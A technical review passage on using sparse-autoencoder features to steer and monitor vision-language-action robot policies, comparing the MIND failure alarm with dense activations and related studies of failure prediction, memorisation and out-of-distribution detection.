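To test whether OpenVLA uses a named feature, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded weight while the policy attempted the task they had not used for naming. They ran the test from six to eight starting states per suite and measured how often the commanded movement went in the named direction.

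Clamping a feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The two weaker results were both for moving down, where the share reached 0.68 and 0.54. On the Goal suite, for example, clamping the "up" feature raised the share from 0.14 to 1.00, and after 20 steps the arm was 22 centimetres from where it would have been without clamping. Clamping other features in the same way, or adding a random direction of equal size, never raised the share by more than 0.08.

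This is some of the best-controlled evidence that single SAE features can direct a robot. However, the 14 concepts cover only seven different directions because several recur across suites. They also don't include "gripper closing next" or "gripper near the bowl", the kinds of concept needed to explain a missed grasp.

In π0.5, clamping two features shifted movement away from the directions they were associated with. A feature named for movement along +x accurately predicted that movement on new layouts, but clamping it lowered the share of steps along +x from 0.36 to 0.06. Clamping random features gave a share of 0.48. Clamping a feature loosely associated with −x raised the share to 1.00, and the policy then failed every attempt at a task it normally completed.

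Ahmed and colleagues traced this reversal to the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases movement along +x. All nine named features they tested, and four linear probes trained with labels, pointed slightly against the gradient for their own decision. They conclude that the reversal comes from how π0.5 represents its decisions, not from misnamed features.

That rules out an error specific to the SAE but doesn't explain the reversal. One possible cause is flow matching, in which the action expert repeatedly receives its own unfinished movement and corrects it. If the unfinished movement is 0.4 and the target is 0.5, the expert adds 0.1. If clamping makes the expert respond as though the movement were already 0.8, it subtracts 0.3, and the movement ends at 0.1. A feature that copies the unfinished movement would therefore predict the action well but push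 it the wrong way when clamped. On the real robot, 57 to 59% of the variance in the expert's activations at the last flow-matching step copied the action, which fits this explanation.

Buurmeijer and colleagues used linear probes to steer π0.5's lifts and grasps in the intended direction, so the reversal can't apply to everything in the policy. But it means that a decision feature in the expert can indicate which way the arm will move without causing the movement.

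### Five numbers per feature and a linear alarm

At every step, the monitor records five numbers for each named feature: whether it is active at any token, the shares of the last 4, 16 and 64 steps on which it was active, and how often it switched on or off during the last 16 steps. The switching rate adds information because a feature that is on for eight steps and then off for eight has the same 16-step share as one that alternates every step, but only the alternating one suggests an unstable plan.

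The alarm score is a weighted sum of all these numbers:

s = w·z + w₀

Ahmed and colleagues fitted the weights to frames from successful and failed rollouts. Frames from a failed rollout count as failure only from the onset of the failure. The onset is the earlier of two points, the last time the robot drops the object and the step by which 90% of successful rollouts have reached a phase that the failed rollout never reaches. They set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of the successful rollouts used for fitting would give a false alarm. The alarm goes off after three consecutive frames above the threshold.

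Because the score is linear, its difference from the average score of a successful frame, s̄, splits exactly into one term per number:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Suppose "bowl grasped", with a weight of −5, is normally active on 40% of the last 64 steps but was active on none of them. It contributes −5 × (0 − 0.4) = 2.0 to the score. Suppose "gripper closing next", with a weight of 1.5, was active on all of the last four steps instead of the usual 20%. It contributes 1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2. If nothing else has changed, the score is 3.2 above average, and the missing grasp accounts for about 63% of the difference. The monitor adds up the terms for all features with the same name and ranks the names.

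This calculation explains the score exactly, but it doesn't establish what caused the robot to fail. When two features usually change together, training may put most of the weight on either one. The ranking was still reasonably stable when Ahmed and colleagues refitted the monitor on 20 resampled sets of episodes. The top concept stayed among the top three in a median of 90 to 95% of the refits.

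The names of the features behind an alarm are also less certain than they appear from the naming tests. The monitor includes every feature named in the fitting episodes, whether or not the name was still accurate in new episodes. At layer 11 of π0.5, the median precision per concept in new episodes was 0.62 to 0.85, below the 0.9 initially required.

### Detection compared with dense activations

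Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that receives the full activations and their running averages. The table gives the AUROC for each and, in brackets, the percentage of successful episodes that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and test | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2) | 1.00 (3) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7) | 0.89 (5) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7) | 0.92 (5) |
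| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 (6) | 0.991 (3) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4) | 0.58 (4) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3) | 0.72 (2) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 (13) | 0.70 (13) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13) | 0.60 (0) |

The named features lose little or nothing compared with the full activations, which is a good result for a monitor with only named inputs, but they don't clearly detect more failures. The π0.5 test had 77 failures and 88 successes, so the false-alarm percentages correspond to about three false alarms instead of five. MIND caught 76 failures instead of 73, at a median of 10 steps after the onset instead of 25. The paper doesn't compare MIND with SAFE or any other published detector.

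The π0.5 result also comes from a model based on decision trees, whose score doesn't split into a sum of contributions. The alarm with the best detection result is therefore not the one with the exact explanation.

Failed LIBERO rollouts last longer than successful ones, which could inflate the AUROC. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compared their monitor with a timer, which was not done for the attention monitor OGAM. The timer, which goes off when a rollout outlasts 95% of successful ones, did so 49 to 158 steps after the onset, while the named features took 10 to 28 steps. A harder comparison would be a checklist that raises an alarm if "bowl grasped" has not been active by the step at which most successful rollouts have reached that phase. The training labels already contain such a deadline, so the checklist might do nearly as well as the named features.

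For LingBot-VLA, the researchers scored only the opening frames, where episode length can't help predict failure, and the AUROC was much lower. In the pot task, 58 of the 91 failures happened after the scored frames, once both arms had grasped the pot. The bell task was a fairer test because every failed arm stopped short of the bell. The named features reached an AUROC of 0.72 on that task, with a confidence interval that overlaps that of the full activations.

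The real-robot results are inconclusive. Eight of 19 stove attempts and eight of 22 cup attempts succeeded, and the intervals for all four values in the table include 0.5. The highest scores, 0.84 (0.64 to 1.00) on the stove and 0.70 (0.49 to 0.90) on the cups, came from different versions of the monitor. Each was the best of several versions specified in advance, so both scores are probably optimistic. A version that did best on two OpenVLA suites scored only 0.68 and 0.43. Ahmed and colleagues blame the recordings, which were short because an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

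### The bowl example

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate MIND's explanations with the gripper that closes short of a bowl. The policy may have misjudged the position or closed the gripper too early. In their example, "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is off, and "bowl grasped" never becomes active. MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early, on the reasoning that a policy that had misjudged the position would have represented the gripper as near the bowl.

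The inactive feature is weak evidence for this because the naming rule allows low recall. The rule also compares features with the true scene, so it favours features that are active when the gripper is actually near the bowl. Such a feature could stay off under either explanation, since the gripper is short of the bowl regardless of the policy's estimate. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could activate the "gripper near the bowl" feature at other moments and check whether the gripper then closes.

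In one recorded OpenVLA failure, the alarm went off at step 66, 32 steps after the onset. The largest contribution, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which reveals little about the cause. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% and a forward movement 13%. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then turned the record into a note describing five decisions to close the gripper and a "lifted" feature that was active from step 60 to step 79. Some of this evidence came after the alarm, so an operator would not have had the same note when the robot needed help.

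The notes are reasonably faithful to the record. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched it. But the notes named the same type of failure as the simulator in only 15 of 48 cases, while a mechanical rule using the same record did so in 16. On π0.5 in simulation, the notes were right for a third of the detected failures. On the real stove task, they were right for three of the eight failures that could be scored. The errors often occurred because features for holding the lid fired briefly when the hand had never grasped it.

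Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the phases that distinguish one failure from another. The mechanical rule scored similarly, which supports the view that the language model isn't the main problem. But a longer list would help only if the SAE had features for the missing concepts. On the real robot, linear probes could read every concept from the backbone, yet the SAE had single-token names for only 14 concepts in the stove task and six in the cup task. A policy that "did not represent" a grasp, according to a note, may therefore have represented it in a form that the named features didn't capture.

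### A test on OpenVLA with averaged image tokens

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) also compared SAE features with full activations as predictors of failure. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded in 51.6% of rollouts. They averaged the image tokens after the first layer, trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the result, and fitted a predictor to the average of the last 40 steps. The AUROC was 0.81 for SAE features and 0.80 for full activations, which agrees with MIND's finding that little is lost by using SAE features.

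The paper's main addition is a better definition of an early warning. The researchers restored saved simulator states from failed rollouts and let the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They define the point of no return as the step after which no continuation from any tested state succeeds. A warning before this point could still allow a rescue.

Before the point of no return, the AUROC fell to 0.71 for SAE features and 0.65 for full activations, with overlapping intervals. A low threshold gave timely warnings for 88% of failures but false alarms in 64% of successes. A high threshold reduced false alarms to 14% but also reduced timely warnings to 33%.

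Much of this signal may come from recognising the task. Success ranged from 12% on a task with two moka pots to 80% on one with a book. A predictor using only each task's average failure rate would reach an AUROC of about 0.70 on the 500 rollouts, nearly the same as the SAE's score before the point of no return. OpenVLA's image tokens also can't attend to the instruction or the action tokens, so these activations depend only on the camera image. The study shows that the scene's appearance helps predict failure, but it doesn't test whether the policy's plans do too.

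Rogers and colleagues also named features by having a vision-language model describe the moments when a feature's activity rose. They then tested how well each description predicted the feature's activity on new clips. The average AUROC over 12 descriptions was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they swapped descriptions between features. Of the 30 rollouts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, across four tasks. In the moka pot task, it became active as the arm stalled beside a pot. Three other features had the same failure rate, but each was tied to the moka pot task, where 88% of rollouts fail anyway.

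### Are most features really memorised?

Swann and colleagues at Stanford classified the large majority of SAE features in π0.5 and OpenVLA as memorised. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this conclusion depended on the method, because Swann's team averaged all tokens in each time step and named features by hand without testing the names on other episodes.

The objection to averaging is plausible, since averaging removes the differences between tokens that Grant and colleagues found essential for control. However, Ahmed and colleagues did not train an SAE on averaged tokens for comparison. Their dictionaries also differ from the Stanford ones in width, layer and recordings, any of which could explain a different result.

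The objection to hand-naming is weaker because the Stanford counts come from a classifier that uses four activity statistics, not from the names. When labelling the 30 examples for this classifier, the team counted a feature as general only if its pattern also appeared in episodes they had not used to find it.

MIND's results don't show that a large share of features is general either. On OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 of 16,384 features (0.2 to 0.4%) had names that held at new starting states. The Stanford classifier labelled 0.45% of OpenVLA's features as general, but the similarity is a coincidence because the two studies count different things.

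A feature that MIND leaves unnamed may still be general, because it may respond to something missing from the list, such as a lid or a shiny surface, in every scene where that thing appears. A named feature may also be specific to one task. Suppose a feature fires whenever the gripper closes, but only in one of the nine tasks. If the tasks have similar numbers of grasps, its recall is about 0.11, which is above the threshold. It can fire in all eight new episodes of that task, so its name still fits at unseen starting states. The Stanford classifier would probably call this feature memorised because it appears in few episodes. Only the test on the tenth task would exclude it from MIND's count.

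A fair comparison would train one SAE on single tokens and another on token averages, using the same policy, layer, recordings and dictionary size. Researchers would apply both the naming rule and the activity statistics to each dictionary and report results as shares of all active features. They would also have to decide when a single-token feature counts as active at a time step, for instance whenever it fires at any token. The test episodes should include new scenes as well as new starting states, since memorisation matters most when the scene changes.

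### Sparse codes as a measure of novelty

Ahmed and colleagues trained MIND's alarm on labelled failures, so it is not an OOD detector. Its score rises only when features change in ways that accompanied failure in the training rollouts. In the earlier example, if "bowl grasped" were active on 80% of steps instead of the usual 40%, the score would fall by 2.0, whereas a Mahalanobis distance would tend to rise for an unusual value in either direction.

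This helps when a robot copes well with a new scene, but it can make the monitor miss new kinds of failure. In the cup task, the best version of the monitor caught all six attempts that failed at the second cup but missed all four that failed at the first. Those four attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned from.

An SAE could also provide an OOD score without any examples of failures. One option is its reconstruction error, which should be high when an activation doesn't fit the dictionary. For example, an SAE with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild (1.1, 0.4) almost exactly. It can't rebuild (−0.5, 1), because feature weights are never negative. The closest it can get is (0, 1), with a squared error of 0.25.

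A monitor could also look for unusual combinations of features. "Carrying the bowl" and "gripper open" are both common, but they should rarely be active together. If they were, the reconstruction error could still be low because the dictionary contains both directions, so the monitor would need to record which features normally occur together.

As of October 2026, no published robot study appears to use an SAE's reconstruction error as an OOD score, and none of the SAE studies of robot policies described above scores unusual combinations of features. Swann and colleagues suggest a related monitor that would warn users when a policy relies on memorised features instead of general ones, but they did not build it.

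The idea has been tried on other models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) combines reconstruction error with the number of active features into an "energy score" for language models, on the reasoning that an unfamiliar input takes more features to describe and is still reconstructed poorly. TopK selection fixes the number of active features, so that part of the score would need an SAE with a sparsity penalty, such as MIND's. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a TopK SAE to detect unfamiliar inputs in classification tasks.

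The closest work on robots reconstructs planned actions or policy inputs rather than activations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) includes a baseline that adds noise to a policy's planned actions and measures how well the policy restores them. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for policies trained by reinforcement learning, includes an ordinary autoencoder that reconstructs the policy's inputs. According to the paper, a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that a state is familiar.

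In MIND, Ahmed and colleagues tested the SAE on layouts that weren't used to fit it. The variance it failed to explain rose from 24.6 to 26.3% in π0.5's backbone and from 19.3 to 24.6% in its action expert. The increase may reflect the new layouts themselves, or the SAE may have overfitted to its training frames. These figures are averages over many frames, so they don't show whether a single unfamiliar frame would stand out. To find out, researchers would need to measure the error at each step of successful and failed rollouts, in both familiar and altered scenes.
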